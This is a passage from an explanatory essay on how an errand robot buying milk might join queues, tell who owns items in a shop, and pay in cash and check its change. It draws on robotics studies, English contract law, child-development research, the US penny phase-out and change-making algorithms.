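The first three are standard. A neural network supplies the social cost, from a map 24 metres across that shows only the people and the robot's destination. When the network detects a queue, it surrounds it with a U-shaped barrier of high-cost squares, open at the back. If the direct route to the counter is two metres long and the route round to the open end is nine, the robot will go round as long as crossing the barrier adds more than seven to the total. It then drives up the corridor inside the U until it reaches the last person, and waits until that person moves.

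To train the network, the researchers generated 500,000 artificial maps with queues of two to five people. Their program drew the barrier first and then placed the people and the destination to suit it, which is much easier than looking at people and deciding where a barrier belongs. The network learned to do the harder task from these maps. On 400 new maps with queues of two to 15 people, it produced a usable barrier in 383 (95.75%). The new maps came from the same kind of generator, so this result shows that the method can handle longer queues but doesn't show whether it would work in shops.

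The researchers also ran it on a real robot, which detected people with a camera. It joined the queue properly whether it started from the front, the side or the back, and followed the line to its destination, which the earlier robot of Banisetty and colleagues could not do. The researchers don't give a success rate for these runs. The person ahead of the robot blocked its view of everyone further up. They solved this by having the robot remember where it last saw each person, and forget someone only when it could see that the place was empty.

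All the training queues were straight, and the network often failed when people stood more than a metre from the centre line. It also became unreliable when the gaps between people reached about three metres. It could mistake a group chatting near the counter for a second queue. The woman with the phone in the example above is 90 centimetres off the line, so the network might well put her inside the barrier because of where she is standing, even if she were waiting for her husband. The robot also needs the counter's location in advance, since the network treats a row of people as a queue only if it leads to the destination.

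#### Who is last, and who is not in line at all

Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues (2024), in *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, tested a robot that kept a queue in order rather than joining one. For 10 days at a children's event in Japan, it wore a guard's uniform, stood near the last person and showed newcomers where to line up. The researchers marked out the queuing area in advance. The robot treated anyone who entered this area and came within 1.5 metres of the last person as the new last person.

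The robot was also meant to speak to people who stood in the area without lining up, or who didn't move forward. It picked out likely offenders itself, but a human operator had to confirm each one before the robot spoke, because the researchers wanted to avoid scolding anyone wrongly. Telling who is in line can be hard even for people. Professional guards told the researchers that visitors sometimes mistake where a queue ends and walk into the middle of it.

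None of these methods would help at the crowded bar. *Social Common Sense Modeling of a Spread-out Queue in Public Space* (2017) describes a robot in a similar situation, handing out flyers to waiting customers whose order is unclear. The robot models the order using people's positions relative to it and the order they themselves recognise. In a trial in a public space, it gave out its flyers in an appropriate order and could also advise a customer who cut in.

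This is the only one of these systems that treats the order of a queue as something people have in mind rather than as their physical arrangement. But it takes as given that the people nearby are customers waiting in a queue. Its robot was also serving the customers, not queuing with them. People arrange themselves around whoever is serving them, so their distance from that robot is probably some guide to their turn, but it would be very little guide for a robot that had just come in to buy milk.

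### A cleaning robot in a café queue

Some airport cleaning robots treat a queue as a set of obstacles. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of two models at work in a large European airport. In one clip, three people are waiting at a café when a robot about chest height turns towards them and heads for the small gap between the first person and the second.

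The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back, opening a path between them. The robot stops instead of taking it, and wiggles slightly from side to side while all three stare at it. After a second or two, the woman second in line widens the gap. The robot's steering wheel spins all the way right, then all the way left. The robot then turns away and goes round the end of the queue, where the third person has to move out of its way.

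The robot didn't hit anyone, so it did well by the usual standard of collision avoidance. But Brown and colleagues point out that it had no reason to go through the gap, because the gap led only to a counter with people around it. Anyone who recognised the queue would have known that at a glance. The researchers chose the clip because it shows the problem clearly, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

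The people in this queue reacted very differently from those in Milgram's. They made room for the robot and were amused by it, presumably because nobody thought a floor cleaner was there to buy coffee or take their place. A robot holding a carton of milk might be trying to take someone's place, and the people around it would have to work out whether it was.

Other customers may find it hard to tell that a robot is queueing, because waiting in line is mostly standing still. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem", first noticed with self-driving cars, in which people can't tell whether a stopped machine is giving way to them or is stuck. In one of their clips, a robot stops in front of a mother and child, who wait and then walk round it, just as it sets off again into their new path. An errand robot that stopped a little too far from the last customer would leave the people behind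 it with the same doubt. It would help if the robot kept the usual distance, faced the counter, moved up promptly and said that it was in line.

### Should a robot's place count as much as a person's?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should take its turn like anyone else. *Hey, Robot! Don’t Cut in Line* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two views in earlier research. Some researchers regard robots as social actors that should follow the same norms as people, while others regard them as subordinate tools that should work efficiently without asserting themselves. Some studies have also found that people give robots a lower social status, and react badly when robots command or threaten but well when they yield or apologise.

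Kim and colleagues tested three behaviors of a real delivery robot at an elevator that could take only one person or one robot at a time. Each of the 30 participants encountered all three. When yielding, the robot arrived before the participant but let them board first. When cutting in, it arrived after the participant but drove in ahead of them. Under first come, first served, the participant arrived first and boarded first. A researcher steered the robot by remote control.

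The same participants also played the customer waiting in an office for the delivery. In that role they watched a 35-second video of one of the three behaviours in an app, or saw only a progress display. The table gives their average ratings of the three behaviours on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who gave the rating, and for what | Cutting in | Yielding | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the elevator: speed of the wait | 3.07 | 4.94 | 5.51 |
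| Person at the elevator: robot's sociability | 3.46 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| Person at the elevator: acceptance | 4.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Customer: speed of the delivery | 5.74 | 5.26 | 5.43 |
| Customer: robot's sociability | 5.30 | 5.16 | 5.23 |
| Customer: acceptance | 5.69 | 5.59 | 5.79 |

People at the elevator clearly disliked the robot that cut in. The customers rated the three behaviours similarly, with no statistically significant differences, though the robot that cut in scored slightly higher than the others for sociability. Kim and colleagues claim in their introduction that both groups found yielding and first come, first served more acceptable and sociable than cutting in, but their figures support this only for the people at the elevator.

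This matters for the milk errand because the sender is in the customer's position. A sender who never meets the people in the shop may not care much how the robot treats them, and may be pleased to get the milk sooner. The people in the shop do care, and they did not choose to have a robot there.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that the people at the elevator did not require the robot to yield, since they rated yielding no higher than first come, first served. That doesn't follow, because the participant boarded first in both cases. Both would satisfy someone who thinks robots should always give way, as well as someone who thinks robots and people should take turns as equals. To distinguish these views, the experiment would have needed a case where the robot arrived first and boarded first. It shows that people object when a robot takes their place, but not whether they would respect the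 robot's place.

There is a good argument that people should respect a robot's place in a queue. If a queue is an order of claims, a robot sent to buy milk is holding its sender's claim. Shops already serve a housekeeper or a child with a shopping list in turn, without asking who the shopping is for. Pushing in front of the robot would make the sender wait longer, even though the sender is at home and cannot object.

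On the other side, people normally have to wait in person, which limits how many places anyone takes. Mann's football fans could share a night's queuing among friends, but somebody still had to be there. A person with four robots could hold places in four queues, or four places in the same queue, without being there at all. The people in line might then fairly say that a robot's place should count for less, though this objection is much weaker against one robot with one carton.

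Always giving way would also keep the sender waiting much longer. In a simple textbook model, customers arrive at random, one clerk serves them in times that follow an exponential distribution with an average of one minute, and the clerk is busy 80% of the time. An ordinary customer waits four minutes on average before being served. A robot that let everybody go ahead of it, including later arrivals, would wait an average of 20 minutes. If the clerk were busy 95% of the time, the robot would wait 20 times as long as an ordinary customer. A robot that takes its turn, and gives it up only when somebody asks, would usually wait much less without taking anyone's place.

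## What may a robot pick up, use and carry out of a shop?

In a self-service shop, a robot buying milk must fetch the carton itself before it goes to the till, and it can reach many things that it shouldn't take. Whether it may take an item depends on who owns the item, who is holding it and what the owner lets other people do with it.

### Owning, holding and being allowed

Possession is physical control of a thing, whoever owns it. Ownership is a recognised set of rights over a thing, including the right to decide whether others may use it. When an owner lets someone use a thing, that person has permission. A customer carrying an unpaid carton to the till possesses it with the shop's permission, but the shop still owns it.

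In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed 11 features that full ownership normally includes. An owner has the right to possess the thing, to use it, to decide who else may use it, to take any income from it, to sell, consume or destroy it, and not to have it taken away at will. Ownership can pass to heirs, and it doesn't run out after a fixed time. The owner must not use the thing to harm others, and creditors may be able to take it to settle a debt. When somebody else's lesser right over the thing ends, that right goes back to the owner. Honoré thought a person could still own something even if a few of these were missing.

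An owner can give other people some of the rights on this list and keep the rest. A shop, for example, lets customers use its baskets until they have paid, but doesn't let them sell the baskets or take them home. A customer's right to use a basket also ends when she puts it back on the stack. So the robot may carry its milk in a basket, but must leave the basket in the shop.

Customers may handle the milk on the shelf and carry it to the till, but they normally may not open it before they have paid.

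The shop also owns the milk in another customer's basket until she pays for it, so a robot that checked only who owned each carton would find no difference between hers and the ones on the shelf. The robot may take only those on the shelf, because the shop lets customers take goods from its shelves but not from each other. The people around her would recognise her claim to the carton, much as they would recognise her place in a queue. If she puts it back in the fridge, her claim ends and the robot may take it.

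A free sample is a gift, so whoever takes a cube of cheese from the tray owns it. But the shop is offering the cheese to people who might buy some, and presumably expects them to take one or two cubes each. A robot that emptied the tray into a bag for its sender would be taking "help yourself" too literally. It is less clear whether the robot may take a single cube home, so it would do best to ask.

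A bag left on the counter almost certainly belongs to somebody, even if nobody is holding it. The owner may have forgotten it, or may be using it to keep her place in the queue while she fetches some bread. The robot may not take it in either case. It could tell the clerk, which would help if the owner has forgotten the bag and do no harm otherwise.

A robot that is low on charge may also find a wall socket next to the freezer. The shop pays for the electricity and hasn't offered it to customers, so the robot needs to ask before plugging itself in.

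### From the shelf to the door

*Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Boots Cash Chemists (Southern) Ltd* (1953) is the best-known Court of Appeal ruling in England and Wales on when a customer in a self-service shop has bought something. Boots had introduced self-service at a chemist's shop in Edgware. Customers took what they wanted from the shelves, put it in a basket and paid at one of two desks, where a registered pharmacist was on hand. Two customers each bought a medicine containing a small amount of a listed poison. By law, a pharmacist had to make or supervise any such sale.

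The Pharmaceutical Society, which enforced that law, argued that the sale was complete when the customer put the medicine in her basket, so the pharmacist at the desk was too late to stop it. The judges disagreed. In their view, the customer makes the offer at the desk, and there is no sale until the shop accepts it. Displaying goods on a shelf is not an offer, so picking them up does not complete a sale.

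Their main reason was that the Society's view would have made shopping impossible in practice. A customer who had put one bottle in her basket would have had to pay for it, even if she then saw one she preferred. Lord Justice Romer imagined the shopkeeper telling her that "the property has passed and you will have to pay". He thought shops with such a rule would lose much of their popularity.

LawTeacher's *Pharmaceutical Society v Boots*, a study guide updated in March 2026, describes the case as still the leading authority on the point. The judges had to decide when the contract was made, but ownership can pass at a different moment. Under English law, it passes when the buyer and seller intend it to, which in an ordinary shop is normally when the customer pays. The milk errand therefore has the following stages.

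| Where the milk is | Who owns it | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | Shop | Pick it up, read the date, put it back |
| In the robot's basket | Shop | Carry it to the till, swap it or put it back |
| On the counter, before payment | Shop | Offer to buy it, or withdraw the offer |
| On the counter, after payment | Sender | Take it away |
| Outside the shop | Sender | Carry it home |

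The shop may also turn the robot down. The Lord Chief Justice, who first heard the case, said it would be wrong to treat a shopkeeper as offering every article to anyone who might come in. Contract law therefore lets a clerk refuse the robot's $10. By the same reasoning, the $3.47 on the label is not yet a promise. If the clerk says before taking the money that the label is out of date and the milk costs $3.97, the robot has to decide whether to offer the higher price. Other laws, such as those against misleading prices, may still protect the buyer.

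If the robot drops the carton before paying, the milk still belongs to the shop, which may ask the sender to pay for it. Once the robot has paid, the sender owns the milk and bears the loss.

The ruling applies only in England and Wales. A robot with a $10 bill is presumably shopping in another country, where courts may choose a different moment. But a self-service shop could hardly work anywhere if customers had to buy everything they picked up.

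### Buying through a robot

A robot is not a person in law, so it can't own milk or make a contract. The law treats it as a tool of whoever is using it. Someone who buys a drink from a vending machine is dealing with the company that runs the machine, and a shop that sells milk to an errand robot is likewise dealing with the sender. The sender makes the offer through the robot, and the clerk accepts it for the shop. Ownership of the milk then passes directly from the shop to the sender, even though the robot carries it home.

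Unlike a neighbour, a robot has no rights of its own. It cannot buy a carton of milk for itself with its own money and sell it to the sender later, or disagree with the sender about whose it is. If the sender has hired the robot from a company, the company owns the robot but not the milk.

If the robot malfunctions and buys two cartons, an English court would probably hold the sender to the purchase. Courts normally judge an offer by how it reasonably looks to the other side, and the clerk couldn't know what the sender had asked for. The court might decide differently if something had obviously gone wrong, for example if the robot tried to pay for the same carton twice.

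If the robot walks out without paying, the shop still owns the milk and can ask for it back. Theft in English law requires dishonesty, so the robot can't be a thief, and neither is a sender who knew nothing about the mistake. A sender who set the robot up to leave without paying would be a thief.

### What children work out about ownership

A person, like a robot, can only infer who owns an object, as Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues point out in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*. Children start doing this very early, and psychologists have studied which cues they use.

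Young children judge who owns an object partly by who had it first. In *Determining who owns what*, Friedman and Neary (2008) told preschool children about two characters who had the same object one after the other. Three- and four-year-olds inferred that it belonged to the character who had it first. Two-year-olds did so only when the object was placed between the two characters. Another experiment ruled out the possibility that the children were just choosing the character they had first associated with the object. Three- and four-year-olds also had difficulty giving up their inference when there was evidence that the first character was not the owner, though they managed it in at least some situations.

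This approach would work badly in a shop, because the shop has every carton first. A child who relied only on it would think the milk still belonged to the shop after the robot had paid.

Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, tested whether children could tell when an object had changed owners. They acted out two stories with dolls for 179 children aged two to five. In one, a child wraps a toy and gives it to another child at a birthday party. In the other, a child puts a toy down in a park to get a drink of water, and another child takes it. After each story, the researchers asked whose toy it was now, who could take it home, and whether the second child had to give it back.

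| Age | At least five of six answers correct | At least five of six answers favouring the first owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 29% |
| 4 | 42% | 15% |
| 5 | 73% | 8% |

A child who guessed every answer would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and the two-year-olds did only a little better. They did well on the story about stealing mainly because so many of them favoured the first owner in both stories, which is the right answer for a theft but the wrong one for a gift. In a second experiment, many four-year-olds thought that an adult, but not a child, could keep something stolen.

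Buying seems easier for children to understand than receiving a gift, at least in a shop. Blake and Harris describe a study by Cram and Ng in which 65% of five-year-olds said a child could take home something bought from a shopkeeper. Most said a child could not take home something the shopkeeper had given as a present. Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman, in *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership*, conclude from this and later work that children understand purchase by the age of four or five. That fairly describes most children, although about a third of Cram and Ng's five-year-olds did not give the right answer.

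Children also use permission to infer who owns something. In one experiment, one character either let another use an object or refused permission. Four- and five-year-olds thought the character who made the decision owned the object, but three-year-olds didn't. In a second experiment, older three-year-olds also made this inference, but only when the character stopped the other by refusing permission. Permission is a useful cue in a shop, where the person who says "you can take one of those" probably works there.

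People also use place to judge who owns something. In a study announced by the University of Waterloo (2018), young children inferred that a man owned the things in his own yard but not those in his neighbour's, even when he was visiting the neighbour. The five-year-olds also considered how things had got there, and knew that a ball carried into the yard by a dog probably belonged to somebody else. If a robot enters a shop with a carton of milk from another shop, anyone who judges by place will think the milk belongs to this shop, so the robot should keep the receipt.

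Children also defend these judgements. Nancekivell and colleagues describe an experiment by Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello in which a puppet took things or threatened to throw them away. Two-year-olds protested only when the things were their own. Three-year-olds sometimes protested on another person's behalf, for example by telling the puppet to stop when it tried to steal somebody's hat. The two-year-olds may not have known that other people have such rights, or may have known but not cared enough to step in. Adults often fail to step in too, as the customers in Milgram's queues showed.

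Young children can be stricter than adults about ownership. In a story from another study, a girl is using a boy's crayon to make a card for her mother, and the boy wants her to stop. In stories like this, children aged three to seven mostly sided with the owner, while adults either sided against the owner or were evenly divided. The adults apparently gave some weight to the girl already using the crayon. A shopper can keep the milk in her basket before she owns it for roughly the same reason.

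Researchers disagree about where this understanding comes from. Some think ownership rights are cultural inventions that children must learn, as Searle's account would suggest. Others think these rights grow out of something more basic, such as animals' defence of territory or people's sense that nobody may touch their bodies without permission. If the second group is right, some rules may be much the same everywhere, and an engineer could build those into a robot once. But according to Nancekivell and colleagues, almost nothing is known about how the development of ownership differs between cultures.

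### A robot that learns whose things are whose

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that uses several of the cues that children use. They tried it on Baxter, a two-armed robot that picked up objects on a table and put them aside or threw them away.

The system stores three kinds of information. One is a graph, a network of links between objects and people. Each link has a probability that the person owns the object. Two people can own the same thing, so the probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1. The system also has a list of permissions for particular objects, such as "don't throw away this wallet". Finally, it has general norms, which look like this:

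`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

This means the robot must not throw away anything that anyone owns. The part after "if" is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given object. Other predicates concern an object's colour or the area it is in. If the system assigns a 75% probability to Alexis owning a wallet, and has identified no other possible owner, it calculates a 75% probability that the robot must not throw the wallet away. A person sets the probability above which the robot obeys the rule.

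#### Learning the norms

The robot learns norms from examples. When someone forbids an action on an object, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions to narrow the rule until it still covers the new example but covers as few as possible of the objects on which people have allowed the action. If someone later allows something that a rule forbids, the robot looks for an exception to exclude from the rule.

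The robot can also learn a rule directly from an instruction. Tan and colleagues rely on Grice to interpret such instructions. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", because the context makes the condition clear. But she almost never means "Don't touch anyone's stuff", because she would have said so. The system therefore checks a new rule against the examples it already has, and may narrow the rule but doesn't widen it.

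#### Guessing the owner

The system guesses who owns an unclaimed object by comparing it with objects that people have claimed. It uses the object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. If Alexis owns three of the four objects at one end of the table, she probably owns the fourth.

An objection can also tell the robot something about ownership. If it knows that it must not throw away owned objects, and someone stops it from throwing away a cup, then the cup probably has an owner. The system works this out with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after its effect has been observed:

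P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) ÷ P(forbidden)

Suppose a carton of milk is standing on the counter near the till. A customer may have paid for it and gone back for bread, or someone may have decided not to buy it. The robot starts with a 30% probability that a customer owns the carton and a 20% probability that this end of the counter is part of the staff area. One rule forbids it to pick up anything a customer owns, and another forbids it to pick up anything in the staff area. It reaches for the carton, and the clerk says, "Not that one."

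If a customer owns the carton, the rules forbid picking it up, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. If no customer owns it, there is a 20% chance that the rule about the staff area applies. P(forbidden) is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Dividing 0.3 by 0.44 gives 0.68, so the clerk's objection raises the probability that a customer owns the carton from 30% to 68%.

If the robot had been certain that the carton was outside the staff area, P(forbidden) would have been 0.3 and the answer would have been 1. The robot would then be certain that a customer owned the carton, although the clerk might only have noticed that it was leaking, because the calculation includes only the reasons already in the robot's rules. Tan and colleagues partly address this by having the system look for new rules when more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with its existing rules.

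#### How well it worked

The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people who each owned five blocks. The other five blocks had no owner. The system had to learn three norms: not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones.

When the system knew for certain who owned what and received permissions for every block, its rules gave the right answer 99.5% of the time. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and uncertain information about owners, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time.

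In another test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and a simulated instructor corrected its mistakes. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When it had to collect the blocks instead, it also averaged 6.3, but the comparison figure was only 8.75. Learning this much from 20 blocks is impressive, but six mistakes would still be a lot in a shop, where each one might mean reaching into somebody's basket.

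In a test with a real Baxter robot, a user stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the user's other red objects alone too. When a second person told it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised. But when the second person claimed that the object was his alone, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away. People could easily steal from a robot that accepts every such claim.

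#### Why a shop is harder

This system allows anything that no rule forbids. That default is convenient for blocks on a table, but most things in a shop should be forbidden unless a rule allows them. Under this system, a new robot could go through customers' handbags until someone objected. If nobody objected, the system would count the silence as evidence that the action was allowed, and Milgram's results suggest that people often say nothing.

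A rule against picking up anything owned would be no better, because the shop owns everything on the shelves and the robot could never buy anything. The system could probably learn to treat the shelf and a customer's basket as areas with different rules. It would have more trouble with the shop's own baskets, because customers borrow them and, as Tan and colleagues note, the system cannot represent borrowing. It also cannot represent the rights and duties that go with ownership, and can learn only norms about its own actions.

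### Newer systems

At least three projects in 2026 have continued this work. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) have the robot infer from context who owns an object and ask a question when it is uncertain. *EgoAsk* (2026) is about people teaching household robots what is special about their things, including who owns an object, where they like to keep it and whether it has emotional value to them.

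*COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns who owns things by watching, without labels, demonstrations or conversation. It remembers where it saw each object and who was handling it, and looks again when its information is old or incomplete. In an office, it could find an object when told whose it was, even if the object had moved or closely resembled another. It can also update its record when an object changes owner. So far it only locates objects, and the researchers have left fetching them, handing them over and asking for clarification to future work.

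These systems are meant for places where the same people use the same things for weeks or months. If a mug is on Casey's desk every morning, a robot has time to conclude that it is Casey's. In a shop, long observation can't help much, because a customer may hold a carton for four minutes before she pays for it or puts it back, and the robot may never see her again. Asking "Is this yours?" takes a few seconds, and most people would do the same about a bag left on a counter.

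## How does a robot pay in cash and check its change?

The milk becomes the sender's when the robot pays for it, so the robot needs to hand over suitable money and check its change. If the milk costs $3.47 and the robot pays $10.00, the exact change is $6.53, but since November 2026 a clerk in an American shop may properly give back $6.55.

### Three ways to pay for one carton

The tender is the money a buyer offers. If it exceeds the price, the seller returns the difference as change. The denomination of a coin or bill is its face value. Everyday American cash consists mostly of pennies (1 cent), nickels (5), dimes (10), quarters (25) and bills for $1, $5, $10 and $20. With these, making $6.53 takes at least seven bills and coins: a $5 bill, a $1 bill, two quarters and three pennies.

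If the robot also had 47 cents in coins, it could hand over $10.47 and get back $7. If the shop rounded the price down to $3.45 because it had run out of pennies, the change would be $6.55, with a nickel in place of the three pennies.

| Robot hands over | Shop charges | Change | Fewest pieces of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $3.47 | $6.53 | 7 |
| $10.47 | $3.47 | $7.00 | 3 |
| $10.00 | $3.45 | $6.55 | 5 |

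Whether $10.47 is a better payment than $10 depends on what one counts. The *penny dilemma* blog post (2025) from the Atlanta Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, defines the burden of a cash payment as the number of coins and bills that change hands in both directions. The 47 cents takes at least five coins, so the robot would hand over six pieces and get three back, for a total of nine. Paying with the bill alone would bring the total to eight.

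Paying $10.47, however, leaves fewer pieces in the robot's purse. If the robot starts with the bill and those five coins, it will have three pieces after paying $10.47, compared with 12 after paying $10. *Fractal behind smart shopping* (2011) studies shoppers who pay in whichever way leaves them with the fewest coins. In its example, the coins are worth 6, 2 and 1, and a shopper with one of each owes 5. If the shopper pays with the 6, they get a 1 back and have three coins. If they add the 1 to the payment, they get a 2 back and have two coins.

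The robot should hand over the extra coins together with the bill. A clerk who has already counted out $6.53 will have to start again if the robot then produces 47 cents.

### What happened to the penny

The US Mint struck its last penny for circulation on 12 November 2025, according to *The Common Cents Act* (2026), an update by the law firm Mayer Brown. By then, each penny cost 3.69 cents to produce. The US Treasury's *Penny Production Cessation FAQs* estimates that about 114 billion pennies still exist, while the St. Louis Fed's *When a Penny Costs More Than a Penny* mentions counts of 300 billion. Even so, a clerk may not have enough pennies to make change. Many sit in jars at home, and CBS News' *The Common Cents Act is closer to becoming law* reports shortages in some regions and surpluses in others.

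For about a year, no federal law covered what shops should do when they ran out of pennies. Some states passed their own rules, which differed. Under the Alabama Department of Revenue's notice *In-Person Cash Transactions* (2026), the last digit of the total determines whether the shop rounds up or down. Michigan let the seller choose, so a shop could ask for either $3.55 or $3.60 when the total was $3.59, an example given in the State of Michigan's *Sales and Use Tax Notice Regarding Federal Phase Out of the Penny* (2025).

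President Trump signed the Common Cents Act, a national law, on 20 November 2026 (White House, *H.R. 10167*, 2026). Under the Act, a seller who can't give exact change may round a cash total to the nearest five cents. Totals ending in 1, 2, 6 or 7 go down, and those ending in 3, 4, 8 or 9 go up. The seller may instead round the change due by the same rule. The Act doesn't apply to cheques, cards or other electronic payments, and pennies remain legal tender.

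In the milk errand, rounding the price down from $3.47 to $3.45 gives the same result as rounding the change up from $6.53 to $6.55. If the milk cost $3.48, the shop could charge $3.50 and return $6.50.

The two methods can disagree when the change is only a cent or two. If a carton cost $9.98, rounding the price would make it $10 and leave no change. But the Act also lets a seller round one or two cents of change up to five, so the robot might get a nickel.

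The Act also lets a business round in the customer's favour. In the U.S. Senate's *Common Cents Act* (2026), an earlier version of the bill that the Senate passed in August, a business can do this even if it has pennies, and rounding is always optional. Under that version, a clerk who has pennies could give the robot either $6.53 or $6.55. For milk at $3.48, the clerk could give $6.52 or $6.55, but could give $6.50 only if exact change wasn't available.

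This matters to shops because, as CBS News' *Trump signs Common Cents Act into law* explains, customers could previously sue a business for failing to give exact change, even if it had rounded in their favour. Mondaq's *States Respond To Penny Pinching With Rounding Legislation* points out that rounding up was also risky because it makes cash customers pay more than card customers, which some local laws forbid. The Act protects businesses that follow its rounding rules, but Mayer Brown warns that it doesn't fully settle what happens to the rules roughly 20 states had already made. Oregon, for example, requires shops that round to put up a sign.

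The Treasury says rounding should have no overall effect on prices, because totals will go down as often as up. That is true if all final digits are equally common. But when pennies are short, a sender whose robot buys one untaxed item at a time, usually at a price ending in 9, would pay only one extra cent on most trips.

Rounding to the nearest nickel is mostly a convention. Shops could have rounded every total down, or to the nearest dime, and customers would have got used to it. But it helps if clerks and customers use the same rule. If a clerk now rounded $6.53 in change up to $6.55, a robot built in 2024 to accept only the exact amount would try to return the extra two cents and hold up the queue.

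### Finding the fewest coins

Most clerks make change by taking the largest bill or coin that doesn't exceed the amount due, then doing the same with what remains. For $6.53, they take a $5 bill, leaving $1.53. A $1 bill leaves 53 cents, two quarters leave three cents, and three pennies make up the rest.

Mathematicians call this the greedy algorithm. Van Cott and Zhang (2023), in *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond*, note that it always gives the fewest coins with US coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, and with euro coins too. But it doesn't work for every set of coins. If a country had coins of 1, 3 and 4, the algorithm would make 6 out of 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 takes only two coins. However many coins larger than 4 the country added, the algorithm would still use too many coins for some amount.

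This can also happen with ordinary American coins if a compartment of the till is empty. Without nickels, a clerk who owes 40 cents and starts with a quarter will need a dime and five pennies, making seven coins, when four dimes would do. Without nickels or pennies, a clerk who owes 30 cents and starts with a quarter can't finish at all, although three dimes would do. A person would probably notice the dimes after a moment, but a robot that knew only the greedy algorithm would report that the till couldn't make the amount.

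There is a method that always finds the fewest coins. It starts with the smallest amount and works upwards, using the answers it already has. Let *f*(*v*) be the fewest coins that make the amount *v*, with *f*(0) = 0. Then

*f*(*v*) = 1 + the smallest value of *f*(*v* − *c*), for every coin *c* no larger than *v*

The 1 stands for one of the coins, and *f*(*v* − *c*) is the fewest coins that make up the rest. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the method gives these results:

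| Amount | Fewest coins | One way to make it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 + 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 + 3 |

To find the fewest coins that make 6, the method tries each coin in turn. Using a 4 leaves 2, and using a 1 leaves 5. Each remainder takes two more coins, for a total of three. Using a 3 leaves 3, which takes one more coin, for a total of two. If the method also records the best coin for each amount, it can list the coins at the end. For $6.53 and the six denominations up to $5, this takes fewer than 4,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly.

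The formula assumes an unlimited supply of every coin, but a real till or purse holds a limited number. A robot should therefore go through the actual coins one at a time. For each amount, it compares the best answer without the new coin to the best answer that includes it. This uses each coin at most once, so the robot never gives an answer with two quarters when the till has only one.

The robot needs this calculation only to choose what to hand over, because the clerk makes the change. To check the change, the robot just adds up what it receives. If it is owed $6.53, then 65 dimes and three pennies are the right amount, though the sender may not want so many coins.

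### When the fewest pieces is the wrong payment

The robot may not have the right money to make the payment that gives the simplest change. The sender gave this robot one $10 bill and no coins, so it can't pay $10.47. If it is carrying 47 cents left over from an errand for a neighbour, it shouldn't use them, because they belong to the neighbour. Even the sender's own quarters may be set aside for laundry, so the robot shouldn't assume it can spend them.

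The till also has a limited supply of coins. *What's in YOUR wallet?* (2013) points out that a cashier with three quarters, two dimes, a nickel and four pennies can make any number of cents below a dollar. But after giving the robot 53 cents in change, the cashier has only 51 cents left and can't make every amount for the next customer.

A seller may prefer a payment that is less convenient for the robot. *Formaleuros, Formalbitcoins, and Virtual Monies* (2010) describes a seller who would have to give up nearly all his small money in change if a customer paid for something cheap with a large note. He might do better to say that he has no change. If a clerk says this to the robot, it could offer any smaller money it has, ask whether the clerk can get change, or try another shop.

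#### Must a shop take the money?

Legal tender is money that the law recognises as a valid way to pay a debt. A customer at the till owes nothing until the shop agrees to the sale, so the shop may refuse a $100 bill for a carton of milk, or refuse cash altogether, unless another law forbids it. US federal law doesn't require private businesses to take cash, but some states and cities do. The Treasury describes pennies as legal tender that people can use "at businesses that choose to accept them".

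A diner who has finished a meal is in a different position, because she already owes the restaurant money.

Some places also limit payment in coins. Under a 1998 European Union regulation, only the issuing authority and a few specially designated bodies have to accept more than 50 coins in a single payment. If the milk cost €3.47, a shop could refuse 347 genuine one-cent coins. Six coins would be enough: €2, €1, two 20-cent coins, a 5 and a 2.

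### Why does the clerk owe any change?

The robot offers $10 only because it has nothing smaller. The milk still costs $3.47, and when the clerk takes the bill, both sides understand that the clerk will return $6.53. If the clerk kept the change, the shop would be charging $10 for the milk, a price the buyer never agreed to.

A buyer and seller can agree that no change will be given. Signs on some buses say that passengers must pay the exact fare and will get no change. A passenger who puts $10 in the box for a $2.50 ride has accepted those terms and usually can't get the $7.50 back. An errand robot with only a $10 bill should get change before it boards or find another way to travel.

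Exact fares also mean carrying more coins. Suppose somebody wants to pay any whole number of cents from 1 to 40 with at most one coin of each kind. Without change, she needs six kinds of coin, worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents. If the seller can give change from a similar set, she needs only four, worth 1, 3, 9 and 27 cents. To pay 5 cents, for example, she hands over a 9 and gets back a 3 and a 1.

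Tips are harder for a robot because they are optional, but staff may still expect them. In the United States, customers normally tip in a restaurant with table service but not at a supermarket till. A café counter with a tip jar is somewhere in between. If the sender asks for a coffee without mentioning a tip, the robot can't tell from the price whether the sender would add a dollar.

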